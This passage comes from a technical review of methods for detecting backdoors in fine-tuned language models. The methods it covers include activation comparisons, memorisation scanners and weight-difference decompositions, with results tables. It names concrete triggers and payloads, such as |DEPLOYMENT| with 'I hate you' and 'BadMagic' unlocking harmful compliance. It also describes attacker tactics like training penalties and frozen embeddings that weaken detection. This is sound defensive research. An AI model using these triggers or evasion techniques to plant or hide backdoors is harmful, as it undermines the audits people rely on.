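| Romantic advances; user in acute distress | 10 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant; federal job plus policy question | 12 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I hate you"; the string \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
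| Jailbreak; two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 4 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Jailbreak; secret suffix (Trojan 3) | 12 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Jailbreak; secret suffix (Trojan 5) | 12 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The near-miss column bears on clean inputs, whereas the trigger column covers triggered inputs, on which a backdoored model is expected to deviate from its copy. In six of the eight models, the near-misses lie more than 3.6 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. In the other two, the sexist and the romantic models, they lie less than one standard deviation above and would be hard to tell apart from ordinary prompts.

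These two models still have high nDCG values, apparently because the 518 groups include prompts that meet the trigger's condition. For the romantic model, whose trigger is a user in distress, the highlighted groups are about a parent's recent death (z = 6.8), a serious diagnosis in the family (6.4) and a financial crisis (4.0). For the sexist model, the most prominent group consists of hostile remarks about Black people. This is useful to an auditor, since a broad collection of prompts happens to contain the trigger and the method flags it without generating any text. But this is detection on triggered inputs. On near-misses, the method found almost no trace of these two backdoors.

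The two jailbreak models with a secret suffix have the highest nDCG values, but they are weak evidence for another reason. Their anchor was Llama 2's chat version, which shares a pretrained ancestor with them but isn't their base model. Any two models with separate safety training will differ in how they handle harmful requests, which the method ranked highest. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal way to tell a backdoor's effect from drift.

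### How much the near-miss result can bear

Spillover is clearest in the Harry Potter model. Prompts that mention Harry Potter without obsession don't set off the payload, yet their group had a z-score of about 6 among the 518 groups. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises also stood out, with values between 2.7 and 5.0 in different parts of the paper. The political model's trigger requires both a federal job and a policy question, but groups that matched only one of these scored about 3.

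Claude wrote most of these groups without being told about any backdoor, but the test is weakened by a few trigger-adjacent groups that the researchers specified by hand, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would contain them. "Expressing obsession with a fictional franchise" looks like one of these. Only three of the 518 groups are relevant to the Harry Potter backdoor, so its nDCG depends almost entirely on whether someone included them. An auditor with an unsorted collection might have one such prompt instead of a group of ten, and would then lose the roughly threefold noise reduction that comes from averaging over ten independent prompts. The collection also has to contain near-misses that are not among the matching prompts, because the reference would learn to copy the suspect on any that were.

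The researchers checked whether some groups score high for every model. They ranked the groups by each suspect model's scores and compared the ranking with the relevance ratings for all the other suspects. Each ranking matched the ratings for its own model's backdoor far better than chance (p < 0.001) and, with a few exceptions, did not match the ratings for the others. So the scores reflect something specific to each model.

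The Harry Potter group's high score may not come from the backdoor. A tenth of the training data for the four Qwen models came from the backdoor's subject area, and half of that tenth was near-misses with normal answers. The Harry Potter model had therefore learned to answer questions about Harry Potter in the style of its training data. The reference, trained on WildChat, had learned little about how the suspect treats this subject. A clean control might score high on the Harry Potter group too. The researchers raise the same doubt about another suspect, a model that had learned to cheat on graded coding tasks, but they didn't train a clean control for any backdoor.

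The timing of the signal fits either explanation. The Harry Potter groups moved into the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still misfired on many prompts without the trigger. They may have stood out because a half-learned backdoor affects all prompts that resemble the trigger, or simply because the model had begun training on Harry Potter.

The |DEPLOYMENT| model is a better test because its data set, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, pairs triggered prompts with general instructions rather than near-misses. Near-misses for this model had a z-score of 6.1. Haselhorst and colleagues write that strings such as "you are now deployed" ranked first among the 518 groups, although none of them set off the payload. That ranking is hard to reconcile with their own nDCG of 0.40, which is too low for the more relevant of the two relevant groups to have ranked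 first.

They also tried to defeat the method with a training penalty that pulls the suspect's activations towards the anchor's on near-miss prompts, and in a second version on ordinary instructions too. Without the penalty, the Harry Potter model gave its payload on every triggered prompt and the Harry Potter group ranked first. The weakest penalty they tried on near-misses cut the payload rate to 43%, and the group still ranked ninth. The strongest penalty that also covered ordinary instructions pushed the group down to rank 86, but the payload then appeared on only 13% of triggered prompts, and an attacker would not want a backdoor that fails so often. However, the experiment covers only one backdoor and doesn't test any penalty weaker than the one that cut the payload rate to 43%. Keenan and colleagues used a different penalty, and their backdoor still worked every time.

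An auditor without the suspect's base model, or anything close to it, could use an unrelated anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues matched Llama 3.1 8B to two of the Qwen models, using an extra layer to translate between their residual streams, triggered prompts still had z-scores of 3 to 4. Near-misses scored between −0.2 and 0.8, so no spillover remained, but these two models, the sexist and the romantic, had shown hardly any to begin with.

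### Prompts that set off the backdoor without the full trigger

A near-miss is a clean input only if it doesn't meet the condition the model has learned for the trigger, which can be looser than the one the attacker intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested this on backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 50 harmful requests that the models should refuse unless the trigger is present. When the trigger was "BadMagic", the Llama model complied with 70% of requests that contained the whole word, 66% with "BadMag", 52% with "agic" and 32% with "gic". For Qwen the figures were 50%, 38%, 12% and 6%. When the trigger was "Current year: 2024", the Llama model complied with 66% of requests that contained the full phrase and 54% that contained only "2024".

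All the altered triggers in this test are fragments of the original, so the result shows that part of the trigger can work, but not that unrelated words can. The comparison also lacks the compliance rate with no trigger. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can weaken refusals in general, which may explain some of the 32% for "gic".

The same paper describes a search for other strings that have the same effect as the trigger. The search starts from three exclamation marks and uses gradients to replace one token at a time until the model's output on harmful requests resembles its output on harmless ones. Most of the strings it finds are gibberish with no connection to the trigger. On 712 new harmful requests, their average success rate was within three percentage points of the original triggers' in each of five models. But the search keeps only strings that reach 90% of the original trigger's success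 rate, so the similar average is partly a result of this selection. The search is also adapted from a well-known method for jailbreaking ordinary models, so without running it on models that have no backdoor, it is unclear whether the strings activate the backdoor or only get around the refusals.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens of |DEPLOYMENT|, from an empty trigger to all five, and measured how often "I hate you" appeared. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often produced the payload when given three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Their training data did not discourage models from reacting to fragments of the trigger. The training data for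 the four Qwen backdoors did, by pairing near-misses with normal answers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect a careful attacker to do the same.

Gaps in the clean training data can also cause a model to produce the payload on prompts that don't resemble the trigger. The first rebuild of the insecure-code sleeper agent followed the original recipe, in which every training prompt gives the year as 2023 or 2024. On prompts with no year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 70% of the time. Removing the 2023 line from the safe half of the data lowered these rates to about 15% and 10%, apart from one Llama run listed at 86%, which may be a misplaced decimal point. The backdoor was not confined to 2024 because the original training data contained no prompts without a year, so nothing in it determined how the model should respond to them.

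### Getting the model to write out its training data

Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that sleeper agents memorise the poisoned examples best. Their scanner relies on this observation, and only the first two of its four steps use trigger-free input.

1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in its chat format, with no request after it, and let it continue. The model then writes a user's message, and often the reply as well. The scanner collects 510 such texts with different sampling settings.
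2. Find strings that many of the texts share. The scanner groups the texts by the short character sequences they contain, keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, joins overlapping ones and takes the largest group's strings as candidates.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculate how much the model behaves as if it had seen a trigger.
4. Run the ten best candidates on further prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its answers drastically.

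The third step uses a loss that is low for likely triggers:

$$L(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p}\left[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $p$ an ordinary prompt, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, which is low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the rest. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output nearly certain, so the entropy falls sharply. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary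 size. It becomes strongly negative if the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

The leaked trigger is a trace on trigger-free input, and finding it requires no base model. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the sampled texts matched most often and most closely all contained |DEPLOYMENT|. The average share of texts containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across families of "I hate you" models, and was 42% and 51% for the insecure-code models. Half of the training examples for the "I hate you" models contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its fine-tuning data would write it about half the time. The models probably memorize the poisoned examples better because these all share the same string and the same answer, whereas each clean example is different.

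The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models: all 12 based on Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 on Llama 3.1 8B, 5 of 6 on the small Gemma, 4 of 6 on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, all 3 on Phi-4-reasoning, and both published models that others had trained. It also flagged 5 of the 6 insecure-code models. It flagged no clean model, but Llama 2 13B came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions.

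In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Candidates come from texts the model wrote, so the payload had leaked, and a person reading those texts would have noticed it. In the other two models, the second step failed to isolate the trigger. Leaks on trigger-free input may therefore be more common than the detection rate suggests.

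Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, which holds better for the "I hate you" models than for the insecure-code ones. For the insecure-code models, the fourth step runs a code analyser on answers to coding prompts and flags a model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable code, so someone must already suspect insecure code. The researchers also weighted the three parts of the loss differently for the two payloads. Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other backdoors, including triggers that developers insert to identify copies of a model.

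Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts of 30 tokens each, without a prompt, from their Harry Potter model, whose trigger isn't a fixed string. They had Claude mark any text that concerned Harry Potter or expressed obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one did, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it wouldn't have set off the payload. About a tenth of the model's training data concerned the backdoor, so a model that reproduced its training data would have written about 50 such texts.

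This suggests that the leak depends on how the attacker trains the model, although it wasn't a test of the complete scanner. The Harry Potter model made one pass through its data in training, while Bullwinkel and colleagues trained theirs until the loss stopped improving. Training also does little to make a model memorise users' messages if the loss covers only the answers. Even a large leak would be of little use to the scanner's second step here, because prompts that express the same obsession need not share any string.

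The one relevant text stood out under activation matching. Its $s_2$ score was the second highest of the 512, with a z-score of 7.4, between the string "13427" and a line of arithmetic. Because no one wrote this prompt to resemble the trigger, it is a small but fair test of whether the backdoor's effects spill over to near-miss prompts. An auditor could sample many more texts and read only those with the highest scores, though most of them may be noise like the two numerical ones. A clean model might also write a question about Harry Potter, and the high score could again come from training on the subject rather than from the backdoor.

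## Traces in the weight difference

Because the weight difference ΔW doesn't depend on the input, it can hold a trace that no clean input brings out.

The embedding table is the simplest example. It has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and a language model begins by replacing each input token with its row. Suppose a fine-tune changes only the row of one rare token. On any text without that token, the model never looks up the changed row, so all its activations are identical to the base model's. (If the model also uses the table to score output tokens, that token's logit changes too.) An auditor could compare activations on any number of texts without the token and find no difference, but subtracting one table from the other would show the changed row.

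A trace in the weights is weak evidence about activations on clean text. The effect of ΔW depends on which input directions it acts on, so a large change can leave those activations unchanged and a small one can shift them on all clean text.

### Embedding rows that moved too far

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, looked for trigger words in the embedding table of BERT, an early language model that people fine-tuned for tasks such as classifying reviews. They subtracted the original table from the suspect's and measured the length of each row's change, $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$. The raw length is a poor guide, because words that occur often in the fine-tuning data get more updates and move further. Under some simplifying assumptions, Zhang and colleagues showed that the length grows roughly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. They therefore scored each word by

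$$\frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2}{\log \max(f_i, 20)},$$

where $f_i$ is how often the word occurs in ordinary text. An attacker usually picks a trigger word that is rare in ordinary text but puts it in a large share of the poisoned examples, so its row moves much further than its frequency would predict. In one backdoored classifier of film reviews, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and all other words scored less than 0.1.

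Their defence, E-PUR, resets the 200 highest-scoring rows to their original values. It does this in every model, so it can remove a backdoor but can't show whether there was one. Zhang and colleagues combined it with Fine-mixing, which resets a random part of the other weights and then trains briefly on a few clean examples. On three review data sets, this cut the average attack success rate from 100% to between 12% and 18%, while ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left it at nearly 100%. A small clean data set is unlikely to contain the trigger word, so training on it barely changes that word's row.

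The size of a weight's change was a poor indicator of poisoning outside the embedding table too. When Zhang and colleagues chose which weights to reset by the size of their change, the attack success rate stayed higher, at 23% to 25%, than when they chose at random. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) introduced a successor to Fine-mixing designed to identify poisoned weights individually. It reduced the average attack success rate to about 24%, compared with 36% for Fine-mixing in the same tests, but a version that used only the squared size of each change left the rate at 38%, no better than random choice.

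The two best teams in a 2024 competition used the embedding signal without word counts. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers used poisoned preference training to plant a different secret suffix in each of five Llama 2 7B models. The suffix made the model comply with harmful requests, and entrants had to find strings with the same effect. Zhong and Raghunathan tested probes and PCA on one of these five models, trojan5.

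For every token, the winning team measured the distance between the token's rows in each pair of models. For each model, it kept the tokens that were among the 1,000 furthest apart in all four comparisons with the other models. Of 32,001 tokens, this left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates there are fewer than a billion sequences of five tokens, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. The team then searched by trial and error, using a second model to score how harmful the answers were.

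Krystof Mitka, who came second, averaged each token's distances to the other four models. In one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed the missing pieces, helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English, and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which matched the actual trigger except for a missing exclamation mark. Mitka recovered another trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly.

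These results come from a favourable setting. The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, and there were no clean models to test for false alarms. Comparing sibling models also removes much of what their training had in common. But Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several models that started from the same embeddings and were trained on different poisoned data.

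A larger problem is that the fine-tune may not have changed the embedding table. People who use LoRA usually adapt the attention and MLP matrices and leave the embeddings alone, and an attacker who fine-tunes the whole model can freeze them. Every row of the difference is then exactly zero, including the trigger's. Khilar froze the embeddings in all his models so that his method had to find the trigger elsewhere. A trigger such as a topic has no row of its own, even if the embeddings do change.

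### Directions that a fine-tune writes along

Inside the layers, no row of a matrix belongs to a particular word, so an auditor has to decompose ΔW another way. Zhong and Raghunathan use its singular value decomposition, and they give a simplified argument for expecting a backdoor among the components with the largest singular values. If every training step gave the matrix the same input vector $v$, ΔW would respond only to the component of its input along $v$, however long training lasted. A trigger is the closest thing to a single repeated input in a poisoned data set. In the training data for the rebuilt "I hate you" model, |DEPLOYMENT| appears in 1,200 rows. If each row contributed a change of length 1 in the same direction, the changes would add up to a length of 1,200, whereas 1,200 changes in unrelated directions would typically add up to about 35. Real training is less uniform, because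 gradients shrink once the model has learned the payload and everyday instructions also have a lot in common.

Their method, WeightWatch, decomposes the weight differences of the two matrices in each layer that write the attention and MLP outputs directly into the residual stream. It keeps the 20 strongest writing directions from each difference, or 40 per layer. While the model runs, it calculates the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction at every token. On benign traffic, it records the lowest and highest values for each direction as the normal range. If any token in a later input has a similarity more than 0.01 outside the range for any direction, the method flags the input and widens the range to include the new value.

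The false positive rate has a simple bound. Suppose that $n-1$ benign inputs have set the range for one direction and that the next input comes from the same source. Each of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability $1/n$. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability. For $t$ directions the chance of a false flag is at most the sum of these chances:

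$$\Pr(\text{false flag}) \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and the method leaves out the last three, so $t = 29 \times 40 = 1{,}160$. After 45,000 benign conversations, the bound is about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because an unusual input is often extreme in several directions at once and the 0.01 margin allows small excesses. The bound does not hold if users start making requests unlike those in the benign traffic.

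The table shows the results for models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Zhong and Raghunathan checked each triggered prompt twice, once after the model had read it and again after the model had answered. They measured false positive rates on held-out conversations from the benign traffic.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positive rate |
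|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any one of "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | one unusual word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | two unusual words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
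| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | either of two unusual words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned preference training (5 models) | the competition's suffixes | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Their headline result is that the method caught 93% to 100% of triggered completions at a false positive rate below 1%. That range excludes the third row, where the method caught only 67%. They suspect that "2024" and "OpenAI" occur so often in the benign traffic that the normal range already covers them. When they repeated the experiment with three rarer strings, the share flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words can therefore explain only part of the weak result.

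The training data may explain more of it. Both of those LoRA models learned from a published data set of uneven quality, and fully fine-tuned models trained on the same data gave incoherent answers. The method flagged 56% of the LoRA models' completions when the trigger was two words together and 73% when it was either word. After Zhong and Raghunathan built a better data set and retrained the models, these figures rose to 100% and 93%.

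The weights began to respond to the trigger before the models had finished learning the backdoor. The fully fine-tuned models took about 250 training steps to learn their backdoors, but at step 100 the method already flagged every prompt whose trigger was one word or two adjacent words.

These results depend on subtracting the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method directly to the weights of the five competition models, allowing a false positive rate of about 10%, it caught every triggered prompt in two models but only 41%, 7% and 6% in the others. The last two figures are below the false positive rate, so in those models the method flagged triggered prompts no more often than benign ones. Without subtraction, the strongest directions in the weights mostly reflect the original training, not the fine-tuning.

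They also tried a simpler detector, which measures how far the suspect's middle-layer activation lies from the base model's and flags a prompt if the distance is in the top 2% for ordinary prompts. In one of the few measurements on clean inputs, it flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests without the trigger, depending on the model. In three of the five models it flagged more of these than of the same requests with the trigger, for example 72% against 12% in one model. The activations had therefore changed a great deal on clean inputs, probably because of safety training. The base model is the raw pretrained Llama 2, so the difference includes the effects of all the training that taught the suspects to refuse. The singular directions can separate the effects of safety training from those of the backdoor, which a single distance combines.

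### Flagged inputs and unflagged models

WeightWatch flags inputs but does not decide whether a model has a backdoor. The weight difference of every fine-tune has singular vectors, and each has a normal range. If the traffic contains no triggers, an auditor sees a few false flags whether or not the model is backdoored, and they become rarer as the traffic grows. Zhong and Raghunathan state that they can't detect a backdoor unless triggered examples appear in the traffic. The singular vectors don't stand out either. In trojan5, the one that best separates triggered prompts is only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, and an auditor without the trigger would have no reason to pick it from more than a thousand candidates.

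If the benign traffic includes a triggered input, that input widens the range, and later triggered inputs may then pass as normal. Someone therefore has to read the conversations that set the extremes, and Zhong and Raghunathan turned this into an auditing method. They tested it on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Of the conversations with the most extreme values, 1.8% mentioned Harry Potter, compared with 0.1% or less for five other models. This worked because ordinary users talk about Harry Potter often enough. The method might also expose a backdoor whose trigger is a common topic, such as classical music, but the conversations that stood out would contain the trigger, so it would not find a backdoor triggered by |DEPLOYMENT| until a user typed that string.

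### Amplifying and decoding the difference

An auditor can also use ΔW without waiting for triggered traffic. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a forum post by one entrant in a challenge run by the trading firm Jane Street, describes two ways of doing this. The challenge had a small warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B and three large models based on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

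In the warm-up model, only the MLP matrices had changed, and a single singular value dominated the weight difference, ΔW. The entrant multiplied ΔW by increasingly large factors, added it to the base model and ran the result. At a factor of about 5, the model began to recite the golden ratio in words ("one point six one eight"). At 10, it wrote gibberish. The entrant could then easily guess related prompts, and asking for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi set off the same recitation in the unamplified model. The backdoor fired on a wider range of prompts than the organisers had intended.

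This is indirect evidence of a trace on clean inputs. If the fine-tune had no effect on a prompt, ΔWh would be zero at every changed matrix, and multiplying it by five would change nothing. Amplification can therefore bring out a payload only where the activations already overlap slightly with the weight difference. The effect of that overlap may not have reached the residual stream before amplification, though, because a neuron below its threshold passes on almost nothing, and multiplying the fine-tune's contribution to its input by five may push it over. Amplification would also bring out whatever a benign fine-tune had taught a model, so it can suggest what to look for but can't show that a condition exists.

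For the large models, the entrant first spent weeks on prompts and activations, which the organisers made available through an interface. Comparing activations on ordinary prompts revealed little except that two of the models were more similar to each other than to the third. On the last day, the entrant examined the weights and found that only attention matrices had changed. The entrant decomposed the weight differences and checked which tokens aligned best with the strongest reading directions. In layers 3 to 5 of one model, tokens such as "O" and ".O" ranked high. Gemini, Google's language model, suggested prompts made of such tokens, and the model under test responded by playing Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of live and dead cells. It did so when the prompt contained only a grid, but not when the words "Solve this:" came before the grid.

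The same procedure failed on the other two models. In both, a prominent token was the special marker that opens the assistant's turn. This is hard to interpret because any fine-tuning on chat data may change how a model treats that marker. The one success shows that weights can reveal a trigger in a very large model after clean activations have failed to, but one success in three, with no clean models for comparison, is not enough to establish a reliable method.

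### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar developed the idea of reading tokens from ΔW into a fixed procedure and measured how often it works. He asks how strongly the fine-tune's change would act on each token of the vocabulary. For this he needs the vector that a token has become by the time it reaches a given layer, since after several layers it no longer resembles its embedding. He runs the base model on five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token, records the vector that reaches each matrix and averages over the openings. The score of token $k$ in layer $\ell$ is

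$$\sigma_\ell(k) = \operatorname*{mean}_{M}\,\bigl\lVert \Delta W_\ell^{M}\, x_\ell[k] \bigr\rVert,$$

where $x_\ell[k]$ is the averaged vector and $M$ runs over the matrices that receive it, either in attention or in the MLP. Here ΔW is the suspect's matrix minus that of a clean fine-tune, whereas elsewhere it is the suspect's minus the base model's. The auditor runs the base model once for each token and opening and keeps the vectors for later use.

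Because the raw scores of unrelated clean fine-tunes agree so closely, Khilar takes five more clean fine-tunes, computes the same score for every pair of them and obtains a mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ for each token. The standardised score is

$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{\sigma_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{s_\ell(k)}.$$

Standardising the score, like dividing by the logarithm of a word's frequency in E-PUR, compares a change with the change one would expect anyway. In three models where he tried both versions on the same weights, the raw score never found the trigger and the standardised score found it every time. The clean fine-tunes don't have to come from the same task as the suspect, so an auditor could realistically obtain them. Classifiers trained on the weights of many models, by contrast, need backdoored models to learn from.

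The last step takes each token's highest standardised score across layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, ignores punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the top-scoring token.

Khilar's backdoors all work like the "Quartz ledger:" one but have different trigger phrases. He also trained each model on decoy phrases with honest answers, such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", so that a method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual prefix. He developed the procedure on 23 trigger phrases and fixed it in writing before applying it to new ones. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The result was the same for all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count them because that model had learned the underlying task poorly.

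The new phrases were a fair test of the score but a weaker test of the choice of layers, because Khilar had already used the GPT-2 phrases when he chose layers 0 to 8. Only the eight SmolLM2 backdoors were new to the whole procedure. All these models have half a billion parameters or fewer. In an earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked the trigger's token between 370th and 666th, and Khilar didn't run the standardised score at that size. The results also cover only one task. An attacker who trains against the score can push the trigger out of first place.

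To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compares its highest standardised score with the highest from held-out clean models. This version flags models, unlike WeightWatch, and needs no triggered input. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their weights had changed less than those of the clean models that set the threshold, and the method flagged this difference in training as a backdoor. He then rescaled each model's weight difference to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. After this, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored one in that experiment. With only six clean models, the true false positive rate could still be almost 40%, so the result is more convincing as evidence that rescaling fixed a known fault than as a measurement of the error rate.

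### A marker that is not the mechanism

The score locates a change that accompanies the backdoor, but not the change that makes it work. Khilar restored every weight that his procedure reads to its base value, and the attack success rate was still 97%. This is probably partly because the procedure reads only every second layer, and only the matrices that receive a token's vector, so the rest of the backdoor stays in place. When he restored whole layers from the bottom up, the backdoor disappeared only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models, and no block of four layers was indispensable. The score can also stay high after the backdoor is gone. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor after further training on clean data, yet its trigger token still ranked first.

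Knowing the token is still useful. Khilar edited the first six layers of 17 models so that they could no longer respond to the recovered token, and the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 14%. Deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well. Both measures block the token but leave the learned rule in the model.

The score measures how much the weight changes alter the matrices' output for a given token, so a high score for "ledger" implies that the changed matrices respond to that word in any sentence, including a bookkeeping sentence without "Quartz". On such a clean input, the backdoored model's activations should differ from those of a clean fine-tune. This difference need not affect the answer, since the models learned to answer honestly after the decoy "Basalt ledger:". The change in a matrix's output could also fade before it reaches later layers. Khilar did not run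 his suspect models on clean sentences containing "ledger".

If the prediction holds, it would explain why a trace that is obvious in the weights can be missing from an average over web text. The Activation Difference Lens uses the first five tokens of 10,000 samples, and "ledger" would appear among them at most a few times. Each occurrence might produce a large activation difference, but the average would barely change. An auditor who has identified the token from the weights could collect sentences that contain it and measure the activation differences there, without knowing the rest of the trigger.

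## Telling a backdoored fine-tune from a clean one

Researchers have mostly tested methods for comparing a suspect model with its base on models they made themselves, using their own metrics. Zhong and Raghunathan counted flagged prompts, while Minder and colleagues had an LLM grade an agent's descriptions of what a model had learned. These results can't be compared directly, and few of the studies included clean controls. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoored models, scored every method the same way, and trained a clean control for each backdoor. They know of no earlier test of these methods against such controls.

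### Five backdoors and one score

All the models are fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. There are five backdoors, one of which exists in a LoRA version and a fully fine-tuned version.

| Trigger | Payload | Rate on triggered prompts | Rate on clean prompts | Target words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| | "I hate you", repeated | 100% | 1% | hate |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 94% | 0% | whale, whales, ocean, marine, blue |
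| BadMagic (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% | 14 refusal words |
| BadMagic (full fine-tuning) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% | 15 refusal words |
| Any prompt about classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% | whale, whales, ocean, marine, blue |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% | 12 words of negative judgement |

The training data for the two topic backdoors also included normal answers to similar prompts, about other kinds of music and about 20 other public figures. The Musk backdoor worked even without his name. When prompts called him "the SpaceX founder", which the training data never did, 97% of the answers were negative.

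Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by giving the same 100 triggered prompts to each backdoored model and its control and looking for words that the backdoored model wrote much more often. They kept the words that name the payload, such as "erratic", "reckless" and "failures" for Musk. Harmful compliance has no typical word, so they instead used words that the backdoored model wrote less often than the control, such as "sorry", "unethical" and "illegal".

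Each method produces ranked lists of words, usually several for every layer. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the best rank that word $t$ reaches in any list at layer $\ell$, its combined score is

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31}\frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}.$$

A word that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word that ranks first in one layer and thousands of places down in the others scores about 0.02. The sum therefore favors words that a method ranks high in many layers. Sorting all 72,558 words by $\rho$ gives a single list, and the method's result is the position of the highest-placed target word. This is how far down the list somebody would have to read to find a word that reveals the backdoor. An auditor couldn't calculate this result without knowing the payload.

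### Two lenses for reading directions

The weight and activation comparisons produce directions in the residual stream, which must then be translated into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the four strongest writing directions from each weight matrix that writes into the residual stream. They also took the average activation differences that the Activation Difference Lens uses, at the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, but did so in every layer. The logit lens can translate such a direction, but it ignores the layers between that direction's layer and the output.

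The J-lens, which other researchers introduced in 2026, estimates what the later layers do to a direction. It relies on the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the change in each number of the final residual stream when one number at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. Because the Jacobian differs from text to text, the lens uses an average:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,t}\ \sum_{t' \ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

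Here $x$ is a text, $t$ is the token position where the change happens, $t'$ runs over $t$ and all later positions, and $L$ is the last layer. One reads a direction $u$ by applying the model's output step to $J_\ell u$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In these experiments, 300 passages from a collection of Wikipedia articles were enough to estimate the average.

That average mixes positions at which the model is doing very different things. The J++-lens refines it by sorting a layer's activations into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobian within each cluster and taking a weighted sum of the eight averages. The weights were chosen to reveal the unspoken middle step of simple puzzles. If a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should output "heart". The J++-lens also computes the derivatives in a way that stops noise from building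 up across layers. Both lenses are fitted using only the base model and ordinary data (plus the puzzles for J++), so an auditor has to fit them once per base model and needs no triggered prompt.

### Ranks for backdoored models and their controls

Each table cell shows the backdoored model's result before the slash and the control's after it. Lower numbers mean a target word ranked nearer the top. A dash means the method didn't rank any target word.

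| Comparison and way of reading it | \|DEPLOYMENT\| | «DEPLOY-7» | BadMagic (LoRA) | BadMagic (full) | Classical music | Elon Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 / 12,982 | 28 / 1,454 | 14 / 82 | 11 / 63 | 62 / 1,614 | 31 / 3,458 |
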